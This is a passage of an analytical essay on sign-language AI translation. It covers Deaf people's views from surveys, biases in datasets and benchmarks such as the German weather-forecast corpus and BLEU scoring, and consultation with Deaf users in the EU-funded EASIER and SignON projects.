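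Organisations mostly sort uses by place, separating stations from hospitals and courts. *Deaf in AI* (De Meulder, 2025) reports interviews in which Deaf people in Europe made finer distinctions. They listed the same high-stakes settings but also considered the kind of conversation. They leaned towards AI for short, one-way, spontaneous and low-impact information, and preferred an interpreter for long, two-way or planned conversations. By these criteria, AI might suit a notice at a hospital entrance saying that the lifts are out of order, but not an hour-long meeting with a mortgage adviser, even though the hospital sounds like the riskier place.

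Conversations can also become dangerous without warning. In *Presentation to the Language Access Advisory Board*, Shaul (2024) told officials in Colorado that low and high risk do not necessarily form a continuum. Shaul, who is deaf, is the chief technology officer of GoSign.AI, a Deaf-owned company that collects sign-language data. He asked what would happen if an automated interpreter failed to convey that he had a peanut allergy. A developer can restrict an app to restaurants but cannot know which order will include an allergy. The app therefore needs a second safeguard, such as showing the signer its translation as text before speaking it, though this helps only people who can read the text.

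Human interpreters provide some of that safeguard. The British Deaf Association points out that an interpreter takes an active part in the conversation and must ask for and give clarification when needed. One deaf person in its discussions asked, "If you ask the AI interpreter questions, can they reply?" Another saw an advantage in leaving the interpreter out, because AI might protect a client's confidentiality in new ways.

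### What individual signers told researchers

Surveys can show how far individual signers agree with the organisations that speak for them. No viable general system for translating sign language existed in 2023, so *U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation* (Tran, Ladner and Bragg, 2023) had to ask people about a hypothetical one. Tran and her co-authors, at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, recruited 32 deaf and hard-of-hearing people through email lists and social media, and presented every question in both English text and ASL video. Participants also had to identify handshapes and signs, which helped confirm that they knew ASL.

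Participants were most willing to use automatic translation when visiting a business, then at self-service kiosks and in informal educational activities. They were least willing to use it for mental health care, formal education and formal personal events. For medical settings, most people chose either the lowest or the highest point on a five-point scale. Only one person was uncomfortable with every kind of device offered. Phones were the most popular device, chosen by 29 people, and only six would wear signing gloves.

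The researchers also asked where participants had wanted an interpreter but failed to get one. Medical settings were the most common answer, followed by professional and educational ones, even though the law requires interpreting in all three. Signers were divided about AI, or reluctant to use it, in some of the places where they most often lacked an interpreter. Developers would start with hospitals and classrooms if they considered only unmet need, but with shops, where the need is smaller, if they considered only willingness.

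Almost all of the 32 people saw both benefits and dangers in automatic translation. Twenty-nine thought it could make services available in more places or at short notice. The same number worried that hearing people might profit from ASL, and that systems might miss parts of its grammar. Twenty-eight feared that the technology might weaken their legal right to other accommodations, such as interpreters.

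Tran and colleagues report that participants who already knew about automatic translation had fewer of these concerns, and they suggest that education might reduce them. But in the paper's averages, the 18 participants with prior knowledge selected more concerns from a list of 41 (32.7) than the other 14 did (26.6), so either the text or the figures are wrong. If the figures are right, informing people may make them more worried, and a company should not assume that objections come from ignorance.

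The #DeafSafeAI study of 2024 was based on webinar discussions, though people often describe it as a survey, partly because of its own publicity. *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI* (2024), by the Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting, calls it a survey of people who use ASL interpreting, then a "qualitative study", and gives no sample size. In a talk included in 3Play Media's *Advocating for #DeafSafeAI Regulations* (2024), members of the group said they had held three webinars in autumn 2023 and sorted the discussion into themes. They had wanted to run a survey in ASL but did not have time. The Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force, which the group advised, ran a separate perception survey.

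The study can therefore show what some Deaf people raised, but not how many agreed. Shaul, who presented the method, said the data did not represent the whole signing community. He also noted that a point everyone agreed on would attract little discussion, so an analysis of themes could understate it. The themes were the quality of the technology, its results and longer-term outcomes, and whether society and the technology were ready. Participants asked who would be accountable for errors, whether signers had consented to the use of their videos, and whether AI would reduce the variety of regional signs. They wanted individuals to be able to opt out and Deaf communities to have some control over which systems came into use.

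*Nothing about us without us* looked beyond the United States. The all-hearing research team contacted more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries and posted in 39 Facebook groups. They offered the questionnaire in ten written languages but no sign language. Between June 2024 and May 2025 they received 42 responses, from 21 deaf, 12 hard-of-hearing and 9 hearing people. Counted by where they had lived, more than half of the deaf respondents' experience was in North America. The survey is valuable for reaching people whom earlier studies had left out, but it is too small to describe any one region.

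The researchers kept the nine hearing respondents, at least four of whom studied sign languages, so that they could compare the groups. When they asked whether sign-language technologies should be developed, the answers were:

| Respondents | Yes | No | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf (21) | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| Hard of hearing (12) | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing (9) | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Including the hearing respondents raises overall support from 64% to 69%. The groups differed much more in how often they answered "Other". A third of the deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents chose it, many of them attaching conditions, while no hearing respondent chose it. One deaf researcher wrote that "if Deaf researchers are involved at each step, I will say yes". If the form had offered only "yes" and "no", she would have had to leave out the condition or reject the whole field. Seventeen of the 21 deaf respondents worried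 about hearing people profiting, compared with three of the nine hearing respondents.

The researchers conclude that the availability of interpreters appears to shape opinion. Nine people mentioned interpreter shortages or limited access when they described the experiences behind their views. Some hoped technology could help when no interpreter was available, while others feared it would replace the interpreters they had. These comments make the explanation plausible, but they come from open-ended answers. The paper does not compare support between people with good and poor access to interpreters, so it does not show how strong the effect is.

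### Could AI cost signers their interpreters?

De Meulder, a deaf researcher, argues that signers could gradually lose their right to a human interpreter without any government repealing it. She uses the term "slippery slope rights" for arrangements that deaf communities first reject as inadequate but institutions later treat as normal. Her precedent is video remote interpreting, in which a human interpreter appears on a screen. Deaf people objected to its use in hospitals because it was unreliable, made trust harder to establish, and raised privacy concerns. Health care providers now consider it acceptable in some medical situations.

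AI translation could follow the same course. Signers accept it in stations and shops, where mistakes do little harm. Officials who already see interpreters as expensive and hard to arrange then see it as a cheaper alternative. They make small changes to budgets and policies, and each change moves a few more conversations to software. Developers extend their products to health care and emergency services. Eventually, a signer who asks for a human interpreter may find that the interpreting service has shrunk. De Meulder imagines a deaf person who requests a qualified interpreter for a court hearing but gets AI translation because the court wants to save money.

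The evidence for this forecast is uneven. The court scene is fictional. De Meulder reports that some European services direct young deaf adults to speech-to-text apps once they have used up their interpreting hours, but she describes this evidence as anecdotal. Experience with video remote interpreting is better documented but mixed. In the global survey, one respondent described a friend with cancer who had to look at the interpreter's screen while in extreme pain. Another said that more doctors' offices now offered remote interpreting, which saved the time needed to book someone in person.

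*BSL is not for sale*, a report from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2025) at Cambridge, reports that British public services are buying AI systems for BSL without adequate Deaf involvement. These purchases are an early step in De Meulder's argument, but they do not show that the same services have withdrawn interpreters.

Some deaf people would like to rely less on interpreters. De Meulder opens her article with a highly educated deaf European who had good access to interpreters but was fed up with them. This person complained of logistical problems, audism and a loss of privacy, and hoped AI might "finally free us from this system". She also quotes Hall, Brick and Millios, deaf American writers who say that deaf people would do without interpreters if they could. Working with an interpreter takes effort that hearing people seldom notice. A deaf client may have to brief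 the interpreter, watch them throughout a meeting, and let them hear about an illness or a quarrel at work.

Other signers have no interpreter for technology to replace. De Meulder acknowledges that most deaf people in the world have restricted access to interpreting. One respondent to the global survey said that interpreters were exorbitantly expensive and often unavailable, and that the respondent and their hearing children had missed out on services as a result. Another recalled being unable to join discussions fully because there was no interpreter or live transcription. For people in this position, the alternative to a mediocre translation system is a written note, a relative's help or no communication at all, so the system looks much better than it would if they could use a professional interpreter.

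De Meulder's argument still partly applies to them. A government that has never trained interpreters may decide, once an app exists, that it no longer needs to. One survey respondent predicted that hearing people would become even less willing to accommodate deaf people's language needs because they would think, wrongly, that "there's an app for that". But this is a much stronger reason to keep pressing governments for interpreters than to withhold the app from somebody who needs to talk to a doctor today.

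One person's choice can affect what others receive. The European whom De Meulder met knew this, and said that saying such things publicly "would cause a storm". If a hospital sees deaf patients using an app, it may conclude that it can stop booking interpreters, even for patients who can't use the app. The #DeafSafeAI participants wanted both individual choice and collective control, but here the two conflict. An association that blocks a product to protect interpreters also takes it away from members who want it. Where interpreters are available, Venade's principles offer a partial solution: individuals can use AI, but institutions must still provide a human interpreter to anyone who asks.

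### Where signers disagree

Signers in any country differ in how fluently they read and write. Venade warns that current AI systems mainly serve deaf people who read and write the majority language well. De Meulder makes the same point about automatic captions, which help fluent readers but not others. In the global survey, 52% of deaf respondents worried about how well sign-language technology performs, compared with 25% of hard-of-hearing respondents. Some hard-of-hearing respondents said captions already met many of their needs. A written questionnaire also reaches fluent readers most easily.

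Schooling and upbringing also affect how people sign. Someone who grew up with little contact with other signers may sign in an individual way that software fails to recognise. Regional differences cause similar problems. Shaul told the Colorado board that the sign for Portland in Maine means "purple" elsewhere. Tim Riker of Brown University, another member of the #DeafSafeAI group, asked whether a system that works for 85% to 90% of people should count as successful if the rest always have trouble with it. Testing with a few fluent signers would probably miss those people.

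Deafblind signers who receive language through touch cannot use an avatar on a screen, however well it signs. The British Deaf Association worries that deafblind and elderly people, who may be less comfortable with digital platforms, will lose access to communication if human support becomes scarcer. Riker adds that deafblind patients need longer appointments, so a hospital system designed for efficient scheduling can harm them before any translation begins.

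People's views of deafness may matter too, but the evidence is thin. *Nothing about us without us* reports that the only two respondents who regarded deafness purely as a disability supported developing the technology, as did 10 of the 13 (77%) who saw it as a cultural identity and 16 of the 26 (62%) who saw it as both. These totals include the hearing respondents, so little can be learned from them about how Deaf identity affects opinion.

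National organisations can gather views that a small survey misses, but their positions are not independent of one another. In the acknowledgements, Venade thanks De Meulder, who had represented the Flemish committee at a parliamentary hearing in 2018, Joseph Murray of the World Federation of the Deaf, and Tom Lichy, who works for the British Deaf Association. Sharing experts makes sense in a small field, but it makes four similar statements weaker evidence of agreement among signers than four separate consultations would be.

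A developer who asks "the Deaf community" whether it wants automatic translation is therefore asking each person a different question. A signer in a city with good interpreters may compare the system with an interpreter she trusts, while a signer in a rural area may compare it with passing notes. One person may imagine using it in a shop and another in a psychiatric ward. Averaging their answers can produce a view that hardly anyone holds, as it would for the medical question in the US survey, where most people chose one extreme or the other.

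More specific questions would avoid much of this. A researcher could describe a particular use, say what would happen without the system, and let people attach conditions to a yes. The researcher could also ask separately whether people would use the system themselves and whether an institution should be allowed to offer it in place of an interpreter. A signer can consistently say yes to the first and no to the second, and a hospital that heard only the yes would misunderstand what she wanted.

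## How do designers' assumptions get into datasets and benchmarks?

Before any signer can comment on the result, a team building a sign-language translation system chooses recordings for the system to learn from, labels that record what the signing means, and a score for comparing versions of the system. Many teams take all three from earlier researchers, along with whatever those researchers assumed about signing.

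### A Deaf-led review of the field

*Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (Desai, De Meulder and colleagues, 2024) examines recent papers for such assumptions. All five authors are deaf or hard of hearing, which they planned so they could discuss bias without worrying about how hearing collaborators would take it.

They searched a preprint server, where researchers post papers that may not have passed peer review, for computer science papers from January 2021 to November 2023 containing the term "sign language". They found 222 and kept those about systems that take signing as input, which excluded papers about avatars. They also dropped unpublished papers from 2021 and 2022, but kept those from 2023 because reviewers might still be considering them. That left 101 papers, about half from 2023. Two annotators coded each paper's motivation, data, labels and use of earlier models, and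 a third settled disagreements.

| What they coded | What they counted |
|---|---|
| Motivation | 64 of the 101 papers mainly aimed to overcome communication barriers between deaf people and hearing society |
| Data | 12 of 43 public datasets did not say who the signers were; 41 of 60 papers on continuous signing used datasets that contain only interpreters |
| Labels | 51 papers relied on glosses; 11 did not specify their annotation system |
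| Earlier models | 34 papers used body-tracking software trained on general actions or gestures; 24 of 59 video-based systems had pre-trained only on material without signing |

Desai and colleagues agree that communication barriers are central to deaf people's lives. They object to papers that treat translation as almost the only reason to study signing, or that portray deaf people as isolated until technology arrives. A few papers had other aims, such as describing the form of signs or predicting how closely a sign resembles its meaning.

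Most interpreters are hearing, so systems trained on the interpreter-only datasets may learn mainly from hearing people's signing. Desai and colleagues cite research in which Deaf viewers had trouble understanding interpreters in broadcasts that researchers use as data.

The inherited models bring further problems. Pre-training means training a model on plentiful data before adapting it to a task with little data. Kinetics, a collection of videos of human actions, is a common source, but earlier work by Desai and others found that models pre-trained on it recognised isolated signs no better than chance. One group that used body-tracking software recommended tracking fewer points and leaving out facial expression, even for full sentences. None of the 101 papers measured the biases pre-training might introduce.

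Even careful projects make debatable choices. In ASL Citizen, a dataset that two of the five reviewers had worked on, contributors copied a model signer's version of each sign instead of giving their own. The team behind another dataset, Sem-Lex, discarded any sign not on a fixed list. If such a list mostly reflects white signers' usage, a team can recruit a racially diverse group and still discard the signs that reflect that diversity.

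The counts are better supported than the explanation for them. Desai and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to hearing researchers who don't sign, but they did not compare papers by who wrote them. The faults they found in ASL Citizen suggest that Deaf involvement doesn't prevent every problem, and they acknowledge that being deaf does not make them immune to bias.

Researchers have since become more open about these weaknesses, but they still depend on interpreters. In *Bootstrapping Sign Language Annotations with Sign Language Models*, Lea, Baltatzis and colleagues describe newer ASL datasets with professional interpreters and hundreds of hours of video, much of it still unlabelled because annotation is so expensive. They use software to propose labels from the video and the matching English text. Other researchers have built a signing version of the game Battleship to collect data,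 according to Boston University's Deaf Center, which hosted a summit on sign-language technology in April 2026. *Cripping AI* (2026) still finds "a huge gap" in the use of deaf-led signing practices.

### How weather forecasts became the standard test

RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather 2014T, one of the interpreter-only datasets, became the usual test for sign-language translation. It consists of German television weather forecasts interpreted into German Sign Language. *A multitask transformer to sign language translation using motion gesture primitives* (2025) reports 8,257 videos, nine interpreters and 2,887 different German words. The interpreters all wear black and stand against a grey background.

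The dataset was convenient because a broadcaster had already recorded the signing along with the German speech, researchers could download it for free, and it came with a fixed division into training and test material. In *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses*, Müller, Jiang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 14 papers on translation to or from glosses and found that all 14 used the dataset and 12 studied no other language pair. They call it a breakthrough for its time, but judge further gains on it in gloss translation scientifically "near meaningless".

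The forecasts are a poor sample of how Deaf people sign. The interpreters were hearing and worked live, so they sometimes left information out or followed German grammar. The German speech is still used as the correct answer. If the forecaster mentioned gusts on the coast and the interpreter skipped them, a system gets a perfect score only if it includes the gusts, even though they were never signed.

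Glosses were convenient because they are text, so researchers could feed them into existing translation software with few changes. Many systems therefore turned video into glosses and then glosses into German. Müller and colleagues point out that signers generally don't read or write glosses in everyday life, so the intermediate text is of little use to them.

### What one sentence loses

Müller and colleagues give an example from Swiss German Sign Language that means "The children are happy because the holidays are approaching." In English, its glosses are:

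CHILDREN REJOICE WHY HOLIDAYS APPROACHING

The five labels keep the main ideas and their order but leave out the signer's face, the timing of the signs and any use of space. The label WHY also looks like a question, although the translation has "because". The signer's face might help show which is meant, but the software in the second step never receives it. With enough examples, the software can learn that WHY often becomes "because". It is then relying on what such sentences usually mean, and could misread a signer who was asking why.

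The glosses in the weather data can also leave out intensity. *Modeling Intensification for Sign Language Generation* (İnan, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) compares two clips that share the gloss WOLKE ("cloud"). To convey "very cloudy", the interpreter repeats the sign, uses more space and takes 17 video frames. For a less cloudy sky, the interpreter signs it once, in 10 frames. In 23% of the dataset, the German text has at least one adjective or adverb while the glosses have none.

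İnan and colleagues tried to repair the glosses by marking intensity, so that "very cloudy" became WOLKE-INT2. But their annotators decided which glosses to mark by looking for words such as "very" in the written forecast. A gloss could therefore be marked for emphasis the interpreter had left out, or lack a mark for emphasis the interpreter had added. The repair restored information to the labels but still relied on the German text to determine what someone had signed.

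Labels can also give a system wrong information about which signs are the same. Desai and colleagues found that WLASL, a widely used ASL dataset assembled from online sources, uses one label, PRESENT, for two different signs, one meaning a gift and the other the present time. It also uses two labels, DORM and DORMITORY, for a single sign, so a system that recognises the sign correctly can still be marked wrong for choosing the other English word.

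### What the rising scores measured

Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures how much of a system's wording also appears in a reference translation. The common version, BLEU-4, is the geometric mean of the proportions of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, with a penalty for translations that are too short. Scores run from 0 to 100.

Suppose the reference is "tomorrow it will rain in the north" and a system produces "tomorrow it will rain in the south". Six of seven words match, as do five of six pairs, four of five triples and three of four longer runs:

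(6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.81

The system scores 81 even though its output puts the rain at the wrong end of the country. "Northern areas can expect showers tomorrow" is correct but scores 0, because it shares only one word and no word pairs with the reference. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which makes such extremes less pronounced, but the metric still rewards familiar phrasing.

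Scores on the weather benchmark rose quickly, from about 16 for GASLT in 2023 to about 23 for SignCL in 2024, but the same nine interpreters appear in the training and test videos. In *Rethinking Sign Language Translation*, Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues (2025) retrained each of three systems nine times, leaving a different interpreter out of training each time and testing on that person.

| System | BLEU-4, interpreters seen in training | BLEU-4, unseen interpreters (average) |
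|---|---|---|
| GASLT | 15.74 | 10.24 |
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.44 | 10.53 |
| SignCL | 22.74 | 4.18 |

The leading system, SignCL, became the worst of the three when tested on unfamiliar interpreters. When one signed that the night would be mostly clear, SignCL translated this as a forecast of rain between Rhineland-Palatinate and Brandenburg. All three systems scored lower even in a round with about 800 more training videos than usual, so a lack of data doesn't explain the drop. Artiaga and colleagues kept each system's original settings, which may not have suited the new setup. Even so, a system that works only for nine particular interpreters is of no use to a Deaf person who isn't in its training data.

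In *Beyond BLEU*, Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026) masked the interpreters' hands to test how much the systems relied on the signing. Three of the six systems kept 80% to 83% of their scores. With both hands and face masked, the five systems trained without glosses still averaged 7.3 points. Researchers use these scores to rank systems, but that average is larger than the 2.5-point gap between the best and worst of the six under normal conditions. Forecasts are repetitive, so a system trained on their usual patterns can produce plausible German from little of the signing.

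Ranum and colleagues propose a different score, in which a language model writes roughly nine multiple-choice questions for each reference sentence, then tries to answer them using only the system's translation. A question about where it will rain would catch the error in the example above. On this measure, the five systems trained without glosses scored about the same, and the one trained with glosses led by 9.3 points, a gap that did not show up in their BLEU scores.

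That result complicates the case against glosses. Labels that omit much of the signing may still help a system learn what the rest means. *Sigma* (2025) acknowledges this, calling glosses "efficient and powerful supervision" while criticising their cost and the information they lose. The evidence is limited because it comes from one system, and other features of that system's design may have helped. The questions also come from the German forecast, so the new score keeps one of the old assumptions by testing whether the broadcaster's information got through, including anything the interpreter left out.

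Systems do much worse on broader subjects. *Findings of the First WMT Shared Task on Sign Language Translation (WMT-SLT22)* (Müller, Ebling and colleagues, 2022) describes a shared task in which teams translated news from Swiss German Sign Language into German. The organisers supplied about 17,200 training segments, more than twice as many as in the weather benchmark, yet the best entry scored about 0.6 BLEU. Because the teams trained on news, the result shows how hard it is to handle a wider range of topics, but does not directly test whether systems trained on weather forecasts transfer to news.

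Open conversation poses difficulties that datasets of forecasts and news programmes don't test well. All the systems in the 14 papers that Müller and colleagues reviewed translate one sentence at a time, so they lack the context to identify someone whom the signer introduced earlier and now refers to by pointing. If a patient described her sister's symptoms and then pointed to the location she had assigned to her sister, the system would have to guess who was ill.

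A benchmark therefore contains a judgement about what matters, even if nobody stated it. This one rewards German wording, relies on hearing interpreters as representative signers and gives no direct credit for reading the face. Engineers keep the versions that score well and discard the others, which might include one that captured Deaf signers' meaning better but phrased its German differently. Deaf people who test the final system never see the discarded versions. High accuracy on a glove's short list of gestures also hides a judgement about what matters.

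### What experienced researchers get wrong

People who have worked on sign languages for years can still hold mistaken assumptions about them and the people who use them. For *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI*, Kamikubo, Glasser and colleagues (2025) surveyed 35 machine-learning practitioners, 19 of whom had experience of sign-language processing. Only 40% of all 35 knew that most deaf people who sign are bilingual. Of those who got this wrong, 43% had worked on sign languages, in some cases for more than ten years. A quarter of all the practitioners thought ASL was a universal language, a mistake the researchers associate with the experienced group.

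The mistaken belief that signers know no written language can affect what a team decides to build, because translation then looks like the only way to reach them. Desai and colleagues found this belief in some of the papers they reviewed.

Kamikubo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between practitioners with and without sign-language experience, but their test had little chance of detecting one. Judging by the published figures, it seems to have compared average scores on the four to six questions in each category, rather than the scores of 19 people with those of 16. The experienced group also had higher median scores. The survey shows that practitioners with experience still have misconceptions, but not how much experience helps.

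The team also surveyed ten deaf or hard-of-hearing ASL signers. Nine wanted work on real-time translation from signing into speech or text, while five chose the opposite direction. Only one chose research on ASL's grammar and vocabulary, the practitioners' favourite topic. Kamikubo and colleagues suggest that better captions have already made speech more accessible, leaving translation from signing further behind. All ten signers had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with about 23% of deaf adults in the United States, so their answers can't settle what Deaf people want. But the answers do weaken Desai and colleagues' claim that a focus on translation is mainly a hearing preoccupation. The criticisms of data and labels still apply, because a translation system has to interpret its users' signing correctly.

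In a second study, eight ASL experts, all deaf or hard of hearing, each met a machine-learning expert online for two hours, with interpreters. Each pair imagined starting a project together and wrote down questions they should discuss, without trying to answer them. The 16 participants produced 150 questions, which the researchers sorted into ten themes and published as a guide for future teams.

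Six of the eight ASL experts and three machine-learning experts questioned the project's motivation. One ASL expert asked, "Why are we doing this (project)?" Four ASL experts and one machine-learning expert raised benefits or ethics, including who would pay for the finished technology. The machine-learning experts focused more on use cases, constraints and deliverables, although one asked, "Why do we need AI for this?" Another wondered whether "TV interpreters with the same outfit and backgrounds would suffice" as data, a description that largely fits the weather benchmark. An ASL expert asked who would assess the data.

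The exercise itself lost information when signing was converted to text. One participant signed a question about whether a project should focus on people, on how the technology functions or on how to present it to the community. The written version read, "Is it the people, function, or exposure?" The researchers recovered the meaning because they had kept the video.

Since the projects were imaginary, the study cannot show whether the questions would change what a team builds. Engineers also may not be free to act on the answers. One practitioner in the survey, who had never used a sign language before, had chosen a sign-language project from options an adviser provided.

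### Does scarcity justify the shortcuts?

Researchers can reasonably defend the weather benchmark. De Coster, Shterionov and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Translation from Signed to Spoken Languages*, argue that shared public data lets teams compare methods, while private data makes results hard to reproduce. They acknowledge that the benchmark covers a narrow subject and contains signing by interpreters, and they suggest testing a method on it before trying other data, perhaps in a local sign language.

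Sign-language data is scarce. Müller, Ebling and colleagues estimate that machine translation between spoken languages needs at least hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs. The largest comparable sign-language collection they knew of had about 70,000.

Consent makes the shortage harder to fix. *The FATE Landscape of Sign Language AI Datasets* (Bragg, Caselli and colleagues, 2021) describes recordings of signing as highly personal, with complicated rights and responsibilities for the people recorded, the data's owners and its users. Recordings are also harder to anonymise than text, because blurring a signer's face removes grammar. Collecting everyday conversations would mean asking Deaf people to let strangers study their faces along with what they say. Broadcasts avoid much of that difficulty because the people in them have already appeared in public, though appearing on television does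 not imply consent to having the footage used to train a model. For the news task, the organisers used only interpreters who had consented to the use of their likeness.

The news task also shows how licences can steer researchers towards recordings of interpreters. One of its two collections features 12 deaf signers, but researchers need the owners' express permission to use it outside the shared task. The other, which draws partly on material from the Content4All project, features three hearing interpreters, and anyone may use it for non-commercial research. Even the deaf presenters read from a teleprompter showing German text or glosses, so their signing may also carry traces of German.

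Scarcity justifies building the weather dataset and starting with it, but not hiding its limits, which are easy to state. Eight of the 14 papers that Müller and colleagues reviewed did not adequately discuss what glosses leave out. The more recent *Evaluation of Pose Estimation Systems for Sign Language Translation* (2026) shows that researchers can use the weather data and still be open about its limits. It lists the data's "notable flaws" and calls for natural signing by deaf people who have a sign language as their first language.

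The argument from comparison is weaker than it appears, because a ranking helps only if it holds elsewhere, and SignCL's fall from first place to last suggests that it may not. Teams also don't always calculate BLEU the same way. Müller and colleagues scored one glossed sentence at 25.61 or 10.18 depending on a single software setting, a larger gap than many of the improvements papers report.

A more realistic test has drawbacks too. When the best system has a BLEU score of 0.6, the scores are little help in deciding which approach deserves more work, so the organisers of the news task also asked people to judge the translations. Teams could keep the weather data as a quick check, hold back some signers for testing, and add material from situations that matter to deaf people. *Cripping AI* suggests situations such as watching the news and attending lectures.

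Someone must still decide which errors matter most. Saki Imai, who led the global survey *Nothing about us without us*, told Northeastern University (2026) that she wanted the Deaf community to "decide what is success". Deaf viewers might, for example, prefer a system that produces a hundred clumsy sentences to one that gives a single storm warning for the wrong region, but BLEU would score the second system higher.

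## What happened when European projects had to consult Deaf people?

From January 2021 to December 2023, the European Union funded two projects to build mobile apps that would translate between sign languages and spoken languages. EASIER received €4 million and had 14 partner organisations, while SignON received €5.6 million and had 17. In its funding call, the EU told applicants to involve users, and both teams brought in the European Union of the Deaf (EUD) to lead that work. They therefore avoided Content4All's mistake of having no Deaf organisation among its partners.

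The European Union of the Deaf's full members are national Deaf associations from all 27 EU countries, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to its *Impact Report 2025* (2026). Most of its staff are deaf signers, but there are only seven of them.

*Lessons in co-creation* (De Meulder, Van Landuyt and Omardeen, 2024) is the most critical account of the two projects. Co-creation is the usual term in European research funding for involving users throughout a project. Van Landuyt, who is deaf, and Omardeen, who is hearing, worked on both projects for EUD. De Meulder, the deaf researcher who warns of "slippery slope rights", discussed the work with them as it went on.

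Their evidence is informal observations, which they had not planned to collect and did not record systematically, and notes from later conversations. It can't show how often a problem occurred or whether hearing partners remember it differently. EUD also has an interest in the conclusion that deaf people should lead such research, but it led the consultation in both projects, so some of the criticism applies to its own work. The projects' official reports have a different weakness, because their writers were telling a funder how they had spent its money.

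### The Commission had already chosen an app

Stock (2019), in *H2020 research calls for project proposals on Digital Accessibility*, presented the call on behalf of the European Commission. The Commission wanted "novel mobile applications translating between speech and sign languages", not fundamental research or a "social study only". A Deaf association could not have won this money just to find out what its members lacked, or to make the sign-language television programmes that Flemish viewers had repeatedly requested.

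De Meulder and colleagues describe the call as requiring active collaboration with users throughout development, but the sentences they quote require less. Applicants had to explore how users could best "interact and cooperate with the application" and to validate the result with a wide range of people. Both requirements presuppose an application. Stock listed associations of people with hearing impairments among the "key actors", but on the same line as sign language teachers, joined by "or". The formal minimum was three independent organisations from different countries.

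EASIER's partners went further, promising in their project description on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research results, to work with deaf communities "in all project stages, from design to validation". But the call had largely settled how to frame the problem before design began.

EUD joined because it expected the projects to go ahead with or without it. It took part in 13 applications, 11 of which failed. In 2018 it had only one employee available for project work, so it had to judge which proposals were realistic enough to deserve that person's time. Its own staff say their understanding of the technology was somewhat superficial at the time. EUD turned down some proposals that looked tokenistic or whose partners would not accept feedback, and it was wary of any that concentrated on broadcasting, where Deaf organisations had opposed avatars. The invitations to join EASIER and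 SignON came from people EUD already trusted, which made it more confident that the other partners would listen.

EUD met SignON's other partners in Brussels six months before the application deadline, taking advantage of an academic conference there. It joined most applications only a few months before they were due. It still helped write both projects' plans for user involvement, because it was going to lead that part, and it advised on accessibility and on how the technology might affect deaf people. In EUD's experience, organisations that attended the early meetings had a much better chance of influencing the work plan, which also affects who gets the money.

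EUD paid for interpreters at those meetings itself, because applicants have no budget for access until they win a grant. It had to decide whether each planning call was worth an interpreter's fee, which hearing partners didn't have to pay.

### Two ways of asking

Both teams started with focus groups, but they organised the rest of the consultation differently.

| | EASIER | SignON |
|---|---|---|
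| Sign languages in the plan | Seven | Five |
| First questions to users | How people might use a translation tool in everyday communication, and what language professionals would need from one | When people would or would not use a translation app, and what they expected of it |
| During development | Two rounds of evaluation with prototypes, in 2022 and 2023 | Workshops, surveys and public events, with no planned occasion to show work in progress |
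| Payment | None for the first focus groups; participants in the two evaluations received payment | None for people attending the public events |

EASIER's evaluations show that people can give specific advice when they have a prototype to judge. *The EASIER Mobile Application and Avatar End-User Evaluation Methodology* (Picron, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2024) describes a first round in which the team asked participants to judge only the avatar's hands. The participants made clear that they also wanted facial movement, emotion and mouthing, meaning the mouth movements that accompany signs. The developers gave these priority in the final period. They had always intended the avatar to use its face, so the feedback mainly changed the order of the work.

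The final round had ten groups of five to seven people, one deaf and one hearing for each of five sign languages. Participants explored the app, answered a questionnaire with every question in both text and signing, and then discussed it. They asked for simpler settings, a searchable archive of past translations, and a layout with the original and the translation side by side. The app's median usability score was 65 out of 100.

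The avatar's ratings are weaker evidence than they first appear. More than 90% of the scores for naturalness and for legibility were 3 or higher on a five-point scale. For legibility, a score of 3 meant that one or two points had not been clear, so a participant could give it after missing part of the message. Participants had also just watched a human signer produce the same sentence, so they knew what the avatar was supposed to be signing. Someone using the app to read a colleague's message would not have that help. ATHENA Research Center's *Evaluation of the Easier signing avatar* also reports that only 16 of the 37 sign language users in the final evaluation were deaf.

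The procedure suited the team's immediate purpose of finding out whether the avatar had improved since the previous round, but it was not designed to test the whole system. Participants judged the app's design and the avatar, while professional sign language translators rated the translations separately. Even if each part scored well, a deaf person and a hearing person might still be unable to hold a conversation through the app.

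SignON reached people through a wider variety of events. EUD and its partners usually held them with local Deaf organisations, often on those organisations' premises. Project staff explained the technology and then took questions. Developers also attended and answered questions, so they heard objections directly from signers. Most events had no more than 30 people, including staff, but the Flemish one drew a much larger crowd because it was part of the national Deaf association's World Deaf Day.

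SignON had nothing for those audiences to try. De Meulder and colleagues report that deaf users gave "very little to no feedback" on the work as it progressed. People could discuss whether they liked the idea of a translation app, but they could not point out that a particular version had misread a sign or left out a question.

SignON's own publications are more favourable. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project's report on its first 18 months, describes co-creation as "rigidly followed" and mentions working versions of the app. The project summary *SignON* (Shterionov, Vandeghinste and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 co-creation events and surveys and three major releases, and claims that deaf and hard-of-hearing people "had the final say". Its 26 authors include Picron, EUD's executive director, and Van Landuyt, who therefore put his name to both accounts in the same year.

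The two accounts agree that SignON consulted people early and often, but differ on how much of the technology those people could judge. The critical account is more convincing on this point because it identifies a specific gap in the project plan, and because EUD led the part of the project with the gap. The summary gives no example of deaf stakeholders overruling the developers.

One event gave the audience some technology to react to. Health Tech World's *Deaf communities co-design sign language translation app* (2024) describes a Dublin performance in which two deaf actors presented Shakespeare in Irish Sign Language. Software tracked their movements, tried to identify objects, and transcribed the interpreters' spoken English. Shaun O'Boyle, a hearing researcher who helped create the event, said the discussion afterwards influenced the uses of SignON's app and other aspects of the technology.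 But none of these tools translated Irish Sign Language, so the audience still had to imagine how the app might behave.

### From emergency news to the hotel desk

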